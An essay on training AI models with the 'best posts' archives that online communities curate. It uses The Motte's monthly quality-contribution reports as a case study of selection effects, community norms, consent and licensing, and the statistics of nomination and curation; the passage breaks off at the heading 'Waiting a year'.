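# Training AI on the "best posts" chosen by online communities

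## What best-post archives are and how a model can learn from them

Some online communities keep an archive of the posts they consider their best. The Motte, a forum for arguing about contested political and cultural questions, has done this since 2018. Each month a moderator publishes a Quality Contributions Report, a list of links to comments and posts, grouped by week and author. In the introduction to the *Quality Contributions Report for February 2026* (2026), the moderators tell readers who want to know how to take part to "look no further" than the report, except perhaps to the forum's rules.

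Such a collection is an *exemplar archive*, and The Motte's procedure supplies most of the terms for discussing the others. The *candidate pool* is every post that could have entered the archive, including posts that nobody put forward. *Nomination* is a member putting a post forward. On The Motte, members do this with the button for reporting rule-breaking, by selecting the option "Actually A Quality Contribution!" (AAQC). The *curator* is the person or group who decides which nominated posts go in. In practice, The Motte has one curator. In *AAQCs Listed by User, August 2018 to May 2026*, the moderator naraburns (2026) describes cutting about 200 nominations a month to roughly 40.

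The forum also has written rules. According to The Motte's *Rules*, the site is meant to be a working discussion ground for people who may hold dramatically different beliefs. Members should describe an opponent's view in a way the opponent would recognize, state their objections explicitly, and give more evidence for more partisan and inflammatory claims. These are *discourse norms*, the shared expectations, written or not, about how people should argue, disagree and reply in a given place. The moderators call their own rules "very subjective", and a rule like "Be charitable" is hard to apply until one has read a few charitable replies.

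Reddit is a large site made up of separately moderated forums called subreddits. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) argues that Reddit's moderators have many tools for punishing people but few for rewarding them, and that punishment cannot teach users what they *should* do. Lambert and colleagues built a tool that helps moderators find and reward good contributions.

The same reasoning makes an archive attractive as teaching material for an AI system. A developer who wants a chatbot to disagree with people fairly would struggle to write down everything fair disagreement involves. Training the chatbot on a few thousand examples that a community has already picked would be much easier.

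Other sites besides The Motte also single out their best contributions. Moderators at The New York Times mark some reader comments as NYT Picks to highlight "the breadth, depth and diversity of the conversation" (The New York Times, *The Comments Section*). LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, holds a yearly review of older posts, and *Voting results for the 2024 review* lists 50 winners out of 4,826 posts written that year. On r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, any user whose view a comment has changed should reply with a *delta* (the symbol ∆) and an explanation, according to the forum's instructions as quoted by The Next Web (2019). Wikipedia's *featured articles* have passed the site's most demanding review, and editors use them as examples for writing other articles, according to MediaWiki3D's *Featured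 articles*, a copy of Wikipedia's own page. Reviewers have since withdrawn the label from 556 older articles, by the count of Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2026). Commoncog (2026), a business forum, has a smaller archive compiled by hand, whose maintainer apologized for a long gap between updates.

### Votes, awards and choices

Community approval can take the form of a vote by everyone, an award from one reader or a choice by a curator. These measure different things, so a model trained on one of them will learn something different from a model trained on another.

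Votes are the most plentiful signal. Many forums keep *karma*, a running score of up-votes and down-votes on a post or user. The New York Times has a simpler Recommend button for comments that readers "like or agree with", and it displays the most recommended comments as Reader Picks, alongside the moderators' NYT Picks. Because the button covers both liking and agreeing, the count doesn't distinguish readers who admire a comment's argument from those who simply share its conclusion.

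A delta records that a particular comment changed a particular reader's mind, which makes it more specific than an up-vote. The explanation that goes with it can also be informative. But a delta can mark a small concession. The Next Web describes an exchange in which the original poster gave a delta to a comment about the medical treatment of obese people, while adding that it spoke to only "a small part" of what they had been thinking. A misleading comment can also earn a delta, since a delta is evidence only of persuasion.

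A curator's choice usually has a purpose beyond the single post. If NYT Picks are meant to show the diversity of a conversation, a moderator has a reason to pass over an excellent comment that resembles one already picked. At The Motte, the purpose is partly to steer the forum. *So You Want to Win an AAQC This Year*, a member's guide to getting chosen, reports that naraburns regards the award as a reward for a positive contribution to the community, not a mark of accuracy. Training a model on these posts may therefore not teach it to be right.

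There is some evidence that readers' votes and moderators' picks favor different posts. Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments* found that New York Times comments with partisan and uncivil terms drew more recommendations from readers, while comments that were short or contained profanity were less likely to become NYT Picks. Incivility and profanity aren't the same thing, so this doesn't prove that readers and moderators want opposite things, but a model rewarded for recommendations would have some incentive to be rude. The evidence from The Motte is thinner, since it is one member's impression, given in a comment under the *Quality Contributions Report for November 2025* (2025), that their own chosen posts were "all low voted".

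Real archives also mix the signals, because the curator chooses from a list that something like voting has already shaped. In that same November report, the moderator calls community feedback the "primary driver" of the selection. Under a report from September 2023, a moderator of The Motte (2023) observed that some users treat nomination as a "super upvote", while other nominations come from readers who have never written a post.

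LessWrong's review is also a mixture. Members vote after the year is over, and they have to skim written reviews of a post before settling on a final vote. According to the review's announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*, the moderators treat the vote totals as a strong indicator but reserve some right to editorial judgement. One commenter there proposed finding posts that were popular but not endorsed by taking the highly upvoted posts and removing the ones that did well in the review.

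### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes these values, and the *training signal* is the quantity, computed from data, that determines the direction and size of each change. Developers typically train a conversational model in three steps.

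*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text, often trillions of tokens, much of it from the web. At each position the training procedure looks at the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log p

The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. The penalty doesn't measure whether an argument is good or bad, and a pretrained model can continue a flame war as readily as a careful exchange.

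An archive can be included at this step as ordinary text, but it would be a tiny share of the training data. At 40 posts a month, The Motte's reports from August 2018 to May 2026 would contain fewer than 4,000 posts, or under four million words even at a thousand words each. A public forum's posts may well be in the pretraining data already. But if a report only links to the chosen posts, the label is on a different page from the post, so the model may train on the post without any sign that somebody chose it. Developers can address this by repeating the chosen posts many times or by tagging them as chosen.

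*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. It uses the same penalty as before but much less data, usually prompts paired with replies that the developer wants the model to imitate. An archive is most naturally used at this stage. If a chosen post is a reply, the comment above it can serve as the prompt, but someone has to supply a prompt for a post that stands alone.

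The last step is training against a *reward model*, a model that scores replies. To build one, developers collect *preference pairs*, each consisting of two replies to the same prompt with one marked as better. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and a common way to turn two such numbers into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

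When two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. The language model then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Archive posts can serve as the better replies in the preference pairs if someone finds suitable worse ones.

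People have already built similar scorers from all three signals. Boing Boing's *Reddit's wonderful "Change My View" forum launches its own independent website* (2019) reported that Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, had trained comment-ranking tools on data from r/ChangeMyView, where people explicitly mark which posts changed a view. *Making the Pick*, a study of editors' choices across 80,000 New York Times articles, proposes models that find good candidates for editors to select. These systems rank or surface comments for people. A reward model does a similar job, but its scores guide the training of another model.

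Lambert and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a Reddit contribution would land in the top quarter by vote score. Averaged across subreddits, the classifiers were right for 77.5% of posts and 73.6% of comments, but always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time. A more informative measure is how often they would rank a top-quarter contribution above one from the rest, which was about 60% of the time for comments and 75% for posts, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers may have been too simple, or much of a comment's score may come from things other than its wording, such as how early it appeared. In the second case, votes on comments would be a poor guide to how to write them.

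### What a list of winners leaves out

An archive is in one sense richer than a set of preference pairs. A pair records only that one reply was judged better than another, and both might be bad. An archived post is a complete example of what the community considered good. But the archive has no weaker posts to compare it with, so it is difficult to work out why the post was good.

A member of The Motte read some court filings to answer a newspaper editorial that their mother had emailed them, then posted the explanation on the forum as "just a casual summary". The forum's September 2023 report included it among the month's quality contributions, which surprised the member. A moderator suggested that readers like honest, clear and thorough posts, but admitted that it isn't always clear why people nominate what they do. If a developer fine-tunes a model on this post, the training raises the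 probability of the links to sources, the plain tone, the legal subject and the disagreement with a newspaper, whether or not they were reasons for the nomination. This is because the penalty in supervised fine-tuning covers every token in the example.

A preference pair narrows down the possible reasons for a preference. If two summaries of the same case are equally long and polite, but the rejected one leaves out the judge's reasoning, the preference must rest on that omission or something close to it. The two responses in a pair often differ in several ways, but over thousands of pairs the irrelevant differences tend to cancel out, unless they correlate with the preference.

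The problem can be put more exactly. What a developer wants to know is how a feature of a post, say its length, affects its chance of being chosen. By Bayes' rule,

P(chosen | long) = P(long | chosen) × P(chosen) / P(long)

The archive supplies only P(long | chosen), the share of chosen posts that are long. Suppose that share is 80%. If 80% of the candidate pool is also long, long and short posts were equally likely to be chosen. If only 20% of the pool is long, a long post was sixteen times as likely to be chosen as a short one. The archive looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires data on the candidate pool.

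It helps to collect the unchosen posts as well and treat them as the worse halves of pairs, but an unchosen post was not necessarily rejected. Of the 4,826 LessWrong posts from 2024, members nominated 671, and nobody cast even a preliminary positive vote on the other 4,155. Some of those were surely poor, and others may have had few readers. *So You Want to Win an AAQC This Year* puts The Motte's weekly threads at over a thousand posts a week, more than anyone can feasibly read. Even a nominated post can lose for reasons that have little to do with its merits. According to the moderator's note in the Motte report for November 2025, each comment that makes the final list counts against including another by the same author.

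A *selection effect* is a difference between chosen and unchosen posts that comes from how the choice was made, not from quality. A model can't distinguish selection effects from quality by itself, and will imitate both. Archives that run for years are also subject to *drift*, a change in what the curator rewards, as distinct from a change in what members write. Posts from 2018 and 2026 may then have the same label but be examples of different things.

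A community calling these posts its best doesn't settle whether a model should copy them. Imitating an archive can teach good conversation only if at least three conditions hold. The community's norms have to be ones the developer wants, and the chosen posts have to follow those norms more closely than the other posts the community could have chosen. The training also has to teach the model that difference, as well as the posts' vocabulary, favourite subjects and length.

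## Deciding which norms to teach and whether a forum has them

A developer needs to decide which norms to teach before judging whether a forum has them. For a chatbot that discusses contested questions, a reasonable starting list is being charitable to opponents, giving reasons, conceding a point when the other side is right, avoiding insults, and choosing a suitable length and amount of humour. The developer could write this list into the chatbot's instructions. A forum's archive is worth using only if it adds something to the list and the forum's version of each norm also suits an assistant.

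### What an archive adds to written rules

The main argument for archives is that they contain judgements about particular cases. A rule like "be concise" is easy to write down, but how concise a reply should be depends on what it answers. A moderator who picks a post has usually seen the comment above it and knows how the thread went. The choice also affects the moderator, since rewarding clever sneering will probably bring the forum more of it. Someone paid to compare two chatbot replies doesn't face that consequence. But the moderator doesn't have to consider whether the post would work as a chatbot's answer.

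Archives may also capture norms that nobody has written down. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes social norms as mostly unwritten and hard to grasp without first-hand experience of a community. The archives also already exist, so a developer doesn't have to pay for the work behind them. The Motte's moderators, for example, have spent eight years reading nominations.

The argument about unwritten norms relies on a model being able to infer the norm from the examples, but some recent evidence suggests that models are bad at this. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a group with two other models that were working on hard exam questions. The two established members followed an arbitrary norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and withheld their reasoning from the newcomer until it did the same. The newcomer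 had only a record of past debates from which to work out the norm, and it mostly failed.

The newcomer model did better when the researchers added a step that edited its messages to fit in with the group, but it then also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was a single symbol, but the model described it as including a second symbol and two words that the other members merely happened to use. Versions that also looked at which messages the group had refused seem to have copied somewhat fewer of these habits. When the researchers capped replies at 200 words and gave the established members wordy habits, such as starting with a sonnet, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply.

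This result may not carry over to fine-tuning on real posts, because the models learned from text in their prompts rather than through further training, and the norms were deliberately meaningless. But the same problem is harder in an archive, because its posters have many habits besides using a favourite symbol.

### How much communities differ

The main argument against archives is that they are parochial. The members of a forum chose to join it, and they share jokes, interests and assumptions that most people don't. A model trained on their favourite posts might use one forum's manners with everybody. How serious this is depends on how much communities differ in what they value.

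Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, studied 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, with 100 per subreddit from 2016 and 100 from 2022. Each comment had a score above the 95th percentile for its subreddit. The researchers showed GPT-4o each comment and the one it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords explaining the highly upvoted comment's success. After merging similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

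Only two of these values, humour and being relatable, appeared in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both 2016 and 2022. Conciseness also did in 2016. In a quarter of the subreddits or fewer, 47 of the values from 2016 and 49 of those from 2022 appeared. Some differences are explicit in the rules. Personal stories do well in many subreddits, but r/legaladvice and r/science prohibit them. r/depression and r/Showerthoughts have rules against giving advice, which is a large part of what people want from an assistant.

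The keywords are rough evidence. Two human annotators checked a sample and found that the comments showed 77% of the values GPT-4o attributed to them. A sample of a hundred comments per year can also miss a value by chance, which would make subreddits look more different than they are. And because GPT-4o was given only successful comments, the list can't show whether jokes help a comment succeed or are just common on Reddit.

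For one group of values, Goyal and colleagues compared high-scoring comments with low-scoring ones. They used existing models to rate comments for politeness, supportiveness and agreement, and combined the ratings into a single measure of prosocial behaviour. More prosocial comments were less likely to be in the high-scoring group in 76.3% of the subreddits with a statistically significant result in 2016, and in 82% of them in 2022. In a few subreddits, including r/science in 2016, the relationship was strongly positive.

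Park and colleagues found more encouraging evidence with a different method. They studied 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. A language model rewrote real comments along one dimension at a time, for example from very toxic to very supportive, while keeping the content the same. A second model, trained on each subreddit's votes, then predicted how well each version would do. It picked the higher-scoring of two real comments 73.9% of the time, so its predictions are informative but far from perfect. It predicted that supportive versions would do better than toxic ones in every subreddit, though by different amounts.

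The two findings are compatible because Park and colleagues compared versions of the same comment, while Goyal and colleagues compared different comments. A polite thank-you may score low because it says very little, and it might score even lower if it were rude. A collection of top-voted comments can therefore be less kind than the forum's average comment, even if the members prefer kindness.

Park and colleagues also found large differences between neighbouring communities. r/askscience prefers serious and supportive comments, while its parody r/shittyaskscience cares much less about support. Users who post in both r/wallstreetbets, a stock-trading forum known for profanity, and r/stocks are more polite, more formal and less humorous in r/stocks. So the norms depend at least partly on the forum and not on the individual users, which is a reason to expect even an excellent forum member to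 write differently as an assistant.

Surveys suggest the same thing. Weld (2025), in *Improving Online Community Governance at Web Scale*, collected 1,481 written answers from 212 Reddit users about what they valued in their communities, and sorted them into nine values with 29 subcategories. A larger survey then asked 2,769 members of 2,151 communities to rate such values. Members of news communities rated trust 2.62 points more important than members of meme communities did, on an eight-point scale. Compared with ordinary members, moderators put more weight on diversity, engagement and safety, and wanted their communities to be much less democratic. An archive chosen by a moderator may therefore reflect the moderator's idea of the forum better than the members'. But Weld's questions were about communities as a whole, including features such as size, so the answers are weaker evidence of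 how people think an argument should go.

Communities with opposite opinions can have similar values. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora et al., 2024) found that r/Feminism and r/MensRights both strongly opposed conformity, and that r/atheism and r/religion both viewed tradition negatively. A developer who picks forums from both sides to get politically balanced examples could still end up with a narrow set of values.

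I'd read the evidence as supporting a moderate version of the objection.

All four studies used Reddit, and none looked at an archive chosen by a curator, but they leave little doubt that communities reward different things. A developer can reduce the problem by drawing on several dissimilar forums and looking for norms they share. Agreement isn't enough, though, because humour was among the most widely shared values that Goyal and colleagues found, and it is one of the least suitable for an assistant to copy.

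### How a forum member differs from an assistant

Forum members can speak from personal experience. Goyal and colleagues labelled 7,752 of their 16,000 comments "relatable", giving the example of a commenter who describes a constant fear that their partner is cheating. Such a comment is honest and possibly comforting from a person, but it would be false from an assistant. A model trained on many such comments may learn to invent a past for itself. The assistant can instead tell the user that people in their situation often describe this fear.

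A member can also argue only one side, because someone else in the thread will usually argue the other. A user talking to an assistant gets only the assistant's answer, and many other users rely on the same assistant. A one-sided case can therefore be an excellent forum post but a poor answer from an assistant, unless the user asked for a one-sided case.

Forum users often reply to one person in front of hundreds of other readers, and they may care more about persuading those readers than the person they are answering. This encourages rhetorical flourishes and jokes for the regulars. An assistant usually has one reader, who wants something from the conversation.

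Forum members can ignore a post, but an assistant has to respond to nearly everything. The best writers on a forum may well skip questions that are dull, confused or hostile, so an archive will have few examples of how to answer them well. It will also have few examples of someone saying "I don't know", since people who don't know tend not to reply.

Members of The Motte, a debating forum, hold very different beliefs, but they have all agreed to have their views challenged. An assistant's user may hold any of the same beliefs and only want help with a letter to a local councillor. A model that has learned from The Motte to test every claim could respond by debating the letter.

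### Which norms should transfer

*Charity to opponents* should transfer, and it is arguably more important for an assistant than for a forum member. If a forum member misdescribes a view, someone who holds it can object, but when a user asks an assistant what libertarians or socialists believe, usually no libertarian or socialist is in the conversation to correct the answer. The Motte's standard, that opponents should recognize their own view in the description, works well here.

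*Giving reasons* should transfer as well, including The Motte's rule that more inflammatory claims need more evidence. How many reasons the model gives has to depend on the question. The developer also needs to check the accuracy of the reasons separately, because a curator may have chosen a post for its contribution to the forum instead.

*Conceding a point* should transfer, provided the model learns it from examples in which the previous comment supplied a new fact or a better argument. Conceding on a forum is somewhat embarrassing, so people tend to do it when they have really changed their minds. An assistant has no such deterrent, and a user who pushes back may simply be wrong, so a model that learns concession as a style could give in to anyone who is persistent. The model therefore also needs examples of someone politely refusing to give way when the previous comment added no new fact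 or better argument.

Developers should teach a model a stricter norm against insults than most forums apply. When Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain why each of 16,000 comments deserved its votes, it declined in 135 cases, citing offensive language or a personal attack in 83 of them. Such comments are rare, but developers should remove them however popular they were. Comments that bluntly disagree with a claim can stay.

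An assistant shouldn't learn the *length* of forum essays. A forum essay has to anticipate objections because its author may not return to the thread for hours, if at all, whereas an assistant can give a short answer and let the user ask for more.

*Humour* mostly shouldn't transfer either. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues found it in every subreddit they studied except r/legaladvice, and r/askscience has a rule against jokes. People go to both subreddits to get a question answered, so they resemble an assistant's users more than members of most other subreddits do. An assistant can still joke with a user who is joking.

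### A good essay as a bad answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant what qualified immunity is and why people object to it. Imagine an 1,800-word essay on the subject that any curator would gladly pick. It opens with the author's memories of working as a public defender, then traces the doctrine from a 1967 Supreme Court decision to the present. It argues that abolishing the doctrine would achieve less than reformers hope, admits that an earlier commenter was right about one case, and closes with a joke about another forum regular.

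Nearly all of this is good on the forum. The memories give readers a reason to trust the author, the history answers likely objections in advance, and other members can make the case for abolition. But the essay fails as a reply to the user. The assistant has never been a public defender, and there is no earlier commenter. The essay also takes about eight minutes to read, and it argues that the objections are overstated when the user wanted to know why people object.

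A good answer about qualified immunity would fit in a paragraph. This American legal doctrine protects officials, including police officers, from lawsuits for damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Critics object that victims often can't find an earlier case similar enough to their own. Defenders reply that officials need fair warning of what the law forbids. The assistant could then offer to go through the history.

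This answer keeps the essay's best qualities by giving reasons and describing both views in terms their supporters would accept. With the memories removed, the essay could still be useful in training as a response to someone who asks for a long, opinionated piece on the doctrine. If the developer pairs the essay with the short question, the model learns to answer short questions with 1,800 words.

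### Permission to use the posts

Even if a forum has the right norms, a developer may not be free to train on its posts. The text's licence, the site's terms and the authors' wishes are separate and can conflict.

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, use similar Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse the text if they credit the authors and release adapted versions under the same terms. It is unclear how a language model could credit the thousands of people whose writing shaped a reply. In May 2024, after Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored answers and suspended some protesters. The protest had little legal force because authors can't revoke this kind of licence, but it showed that people who agree to share their writing may still object to a particular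 use.

Reddit sells access to its members' posts. In 2024 it signed an agreement with Google worth an estimated $60 million a year, according to TMTPost's *Reddit跌超10%，据报考虑终止谷歌对其平台的访问权限* (2026, in Chinese). By July 2026 the two companies were negotiating a renewal, and Reddit was reportedly considering cutting off Google's access because Google's AI summaries were answering questions without sending people to Reddit. Soon afterwards, Reddit's shares fell 21% when its earnings report included no new licensing deals, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

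Reddit has also sued companies it accuses of taking posts without a licence. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping posts to train its chatbot, Claude. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the claims as breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (here, interference with Reddit's computers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. Copyright infringement isn't among them. An attorney quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* said copyright claims are harder to prove. Suing over a contract also avoids the fair use defence, which applies only to copyright and has helped AI companies in cases about books.

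Anthropic argued that Reddit's lawsuit was really a copyright case and belonged in federal court. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent it back to a California state court. That ruling decided only where the case will be heard, and as of Rijo's report in late September, Anthropic hadn't yet had to answer the allegations on their merits. If Reddit wins, a developer could be liable for how it collected posts even where copyright law would have allowed the copying.

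In a second suit, filed in October 2025, Reddit alleges that the data scraper SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity wrongly obtained Reddit posts through Google's search results. The technology blog Techdirt objected to the suit in *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). A Manhattan federal judge let most of the case proceed at the end of July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

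Collecting the posts is also getting harder. In *Reddit to Remove RSS*, Tsai (2026) quotes Reddit's announcement that on November 13, 2026, it would stop supporting RSS feeds, which let other programs follow new posts. Public access to Reddit's API, the interface through which outside programs request data, is due to end in March 2027. This affects The Motte's archive too, because the community posted on Reddit until it moved to its own site in 2022.

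Some authors will have deleted their posts after a curator chose them. Goyal and colleagues excluded deleted comments and comments from deleted accounts, out of respect for authors who no longer wanted their writing to be visible. Weld notes that clever scraping can sometimes recover deleted material, but that this raises ethical concerns. Developers should follow Goyal and colleagues and check for deletions again before each training run, because removing a post from a dataset doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it.

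Forum rules about AI may not establish whether developers have consent to train on the posts. r/ChangeMyView, for instance, prohibits undisclosed AI-generated comments, a rule that researchers broke in a much-criticized experiment. But that rule governs what people may post and doesn't cover training.

The simplest solution is to ask permission. This is feasible for The Motte's archive, which has fewer than 4,000 posts that naraburns has already sorted by author, though it would be hopeless for a dataset covering much of the web. A developer could write to the moderators and then to the authors, starting with the most prolific. If many authors refuse or can't be reached, the developer should check whether the remaining posts still resemble the whole archive.

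## How posts get into an archive

A developer who has found a forum with suitable norms and has permission to use its posts still needs to know how the forum chose the best ones. Every selection procedure favours some posts over others that are equally good. The procedure also determines what records exist besides the list of winners, such as rejected nominations or written reasons for the choices.

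### The Motte's procedure

On The Motte, a post needs only one nomination through the report button to reach the curator's list. A program called the janitor bot has compiled this list since late 2019. The curator, naraburns, cuts it from about 200 posts a month to roughly 40, and the bot then does most of the formatting for the monthly report.

In theory the other moderators share this job, but one of them commented under *So You Want to Win an AAQC This Year* that they "pretty much never" look at the folder of nominations.

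In replies to members, naraburns has said that nominations matter most in deciding which posts to cut, and that the rest is "my judgment". The curator doesn't always know why a post attracted so many nominations, but may include it because of them if it doesn't seem to break the rules.

One disputed choice was a post about the wizards in Harry Potter who look down on people without magic. One member asked what made it a quality post, and another objected to its implications for real life. naraburns answered that the post had plenty of nominations and made an interesting point, and that the awards are "not personality awards, or endorsements, or judgments of moral character". The guide likewise describes the award as a reward for contributing to the community, not for being accurate. A developer can't assume that anyone at the forum checked a chosen post's facts or approved of its conclusion.

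The same member suggested publishing fewer selections and giving reasons for them. naraburns refused, because explaining every entry would take so much work that the report would stop appearing. That is sensible for a volunteer, but it means the archive has thousands of labels and almost no explanations.

### Who wrote the chosen posts

When a member asked for a list of selections by author, the curator tried to make one with the AI model Claude and ended up pasting dozens of old reports into a faulty tool. In *AAQCs Listed by User, August 2018 to March 2026*, naraburns warns that the result is "definitely full of errors". A hand count gives about 4,960 selections under 1,105 names. That averages 54 a month, so earlier reports must have been longer than today's. The whole archive is closer to 5,000 posts than to the 4,000 or fewer that the current rate implies.

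| Names on the list | Selections | Share of all selections |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 most selected | 811 | 16% |
| The next 40 (20 or more each) | 1,224 | 25% |
| 481 names with 2 to 19 each | 2,351 | 47% |
| 574 names with 1 each | 574 | 12% |

Fifty people, under 5% of the total, wrote 41% of the selected posts. A model trained on the whole archive would learn a good deal about how they write.

The true concentration is probably higher, because the list counts each spelling and each account as a separate person. A member called Dean appears once with 62 selections and again with 44 under an older username. Some of the names with a single selection are a moderator's typing errors. The tool also skipped entries with brackets in their descriptions, and naraburns thinks it missed a few dozen by TracingWoodgrains, who is already second on the list with 98.

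Many of the links are dead because the authors deleted their comments, and the list doesn't mark which ones. A developer could therefore collect only part of the archive, and that part leans towards authors who are happy to leave their old opinions online.

An author's count depends partly on how much they write, so a high count doesn't show that their posts are unusually good. naraburns considers longevity the main reason for the largest totals. One member who commented under the list had written only 85 comments on the current site, and 23 of them (27%) had won. At the forum's average rate of about 1%, 23 wins would take 2,300 comments. The member said they write only occasional long posts, mostly replies to top-level posts, and seldom comment further down a thread. They added that this was probably a good way to get a high ratio but a poor way to keep conversations going.

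That last point matters for chatbots because many of their replies come later in a conversation. If long, self-contained replies to top-level posts are much more likely to be chosen than the fourth reply in an exchange, the archive will have few examples of someone asking a clarifying question or answering a follow-up.

The curator, naraburns, has the most selections of anyone, with 111. This doesn't prove favouritism, because naraburns has been a prolific commenter since the forum began, and readers have to nominate the curator's posts like anyone else's. But if the other moderators rarely look at the nominations, nobody independent decides whether those posts get in. A developer could leave them out, which would remove about 2% of the archive.

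Winning may also make further wins more likely, because lighter penalties help frequent winners stay on the forum. When a member received a short ban for swearing at someone, naraburns explained its length by pointing to the member's record of quality contributions, and said that moderators give lighter penalties to people with good records. The penalties still escalate if the behaviour continues.

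Developers can reduce the concentration by limiting how many posts they take from each name. A limit of 20 would remove about 1,035 posts, a fifth of the archive, and lower the fifty names' share from 41% to 25%. They would need to merge the duplicate usernames first, because otherwise Dean could have 20 posts under each of two names.

### The two gates

A post has to pass two gates to enter The Motte's archive, nomination by a reader and acceptance by the curator. Its chance of getting in is the product of two probabilities:

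P(chosen) = P(nominated) × P(accepted given nominated)

According to *So You Want to Win an AAQC This Year*, the forum's weekly threads get over a thousand posts a week, or at least 4,300 a month. If each of the 200 monthly nominations is for a different post, readers nominate about 4.6% of posts. The curator accepts 40 of those 200, or 20%, so about 0.9% of all posts get into the archive.

This is an average, and the chance varies a lot from week to week. The *Quality Contributions Report for April 2026* lists two authors for the week of March 30 and eleven for the week after. The second week may have had better posts, or it may have had a livelier subject or more readers willing to nominate.

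The nomination gate depends heavily on how many people see a post. Suppose each reader independently has a probability q of nominating it. With n readers,

P(nominated) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each reader has a one in a thousand chance of nominating a post, a post with 20 readers has a 2% chance of being nominated, and the same post with 200 readers has an 18% chance. A post that appears early in a busy thread can therefore be about nine times as likely to be nominated as an identical one that appears late.

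Readers also differ in how often they nominate. The guide guesses that a few "super nominators", each with favourite topics, nominate far more often than everyone else. If one of the 20 readers in the example has a one in ten chance of nominating the post, while the others still have one in a thousand, the post's chance of nomination rises from 2% to almost 12%. Nobody has published data on who nominates, but if the guess is right, the interests of a handful of people strongly affect what the curator reads.

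Uneven nominations can skew an archive toward one topic even when the curator is fair. Imagine that a forum has 4,000 posts a month, half of them about elections, and that the election posts are as good as the others. Readers nominate 7.5% of the election posts and 2.5% of the others, which gives the curator 150 election posts and 50 others. The curator accepts 20% of each group. The archive gains 30 election posts and 10 others, so three quarters of its new posts are about elections, compared with half of the forum's.

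More generally, if a topic has a share s of the pool and readers nominate it three times as often as other topics, its share of the archive is

3s / (1 + 2s)

A topic that makes up a quarter of the pool would fill half of the archive. The curator can't notice this by reading the nominations carefully, because the missing posts were never nominated.

A curator who knew about the imbalance would do better to read a random sample of the posts that nobody nominated, and add the best of them to the list, than to accept 20 posts from each half. Accepting 20 from each would mean taking 40% of the nominated posts on other subjects and only 13% of those on elections, so the standard for the other subjects would be lower. Reading the sample takes more time, though, and the volunteers who run these archives tend to be short of it.

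Because readers nominate posts and a curator then selects from them, a developer may want to ask a forum for all its nominations as well as the winners. Comparing the 40 accepted posts with the 160 rejected nominations would show what the curator prefers. To see what readers prefer, a developer could compare all 200 nominations with the rest of the pool. The published reports contain only the 40 accepted posts, which reflect both preferences. naraburns mentions that Zorba, who runs the site, keeps the final selections in a database. If Zorba has also kept the bot's full lists, they might be more useful to a developer than another year of winners.

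### Why winners are worse than they look

Even with a fair nomination process, the posts a curator ranks highest are usually not as good as their rank suggests. They rank highly partly because they are good and partly because the curator happens to overrate them, while equally good posts that the curator happens to underrate are left out. An independent assessment of the selected posts would tend to put them closer to the average, an effect statisticians call *regression to the mean*.

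To see how large the effect can be, suppose for now that the curator reads every post and picks the top 1%. Suppose also that the curator's judgement and true quality, meaning whatever the developer wants the model to learn, both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each is measured on a scale where the average post scores 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 1.

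The cut-off for the top 1% is then 2.33. The average judgement score of the posts above it is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction of posts chosen:

0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67

If judgement and quality correlated perfectly, the average quality of the chosen posts would be 2.67 as well. With a correlation of 0.5, it is only half as high:

average quality = 0.5 × 2.67 ≈ 1.33

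The archive's typical post, with a quality of 1.33, is better than about 91% of the pool, so the archive is still far better than a random sample. But only about 13% of the chosen posts would belong in the top 1% by quality, and about 6% would be worse than the forum's average post.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for any of these archives. The actual correlation could be low even if the curator makes no mistakes, because recognizing good contributions to a community is a different skill from judging how an assistant should answer questions.

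Stricter selection helps less than one might expect. With the same correlation, the top 10% of posts have an average quality of 0.88 and the top 1% have an average of 1.33, but the top 1% gives the developer only a tenth as many examples. For supervised fine-tuning, the larger set may well be more useful.

A second opinion is a better remedy. Suppose readers nominate the 5% of posts that they judge best, and the curator accepts the best 20% of those. As before, 1% of posts get in. If both judgements correlate with quality at 0.5 and their errors are unrelated, the average quality of the chosen posts is about 1.6 instead of 1.33. This advantage would disappear if the curator just took the posts with the most nominations instead of judging them independently. At The Motte, the number of nominations is the most important factor, so the curator's selection probably adds less than in this example.

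### Waiting a year

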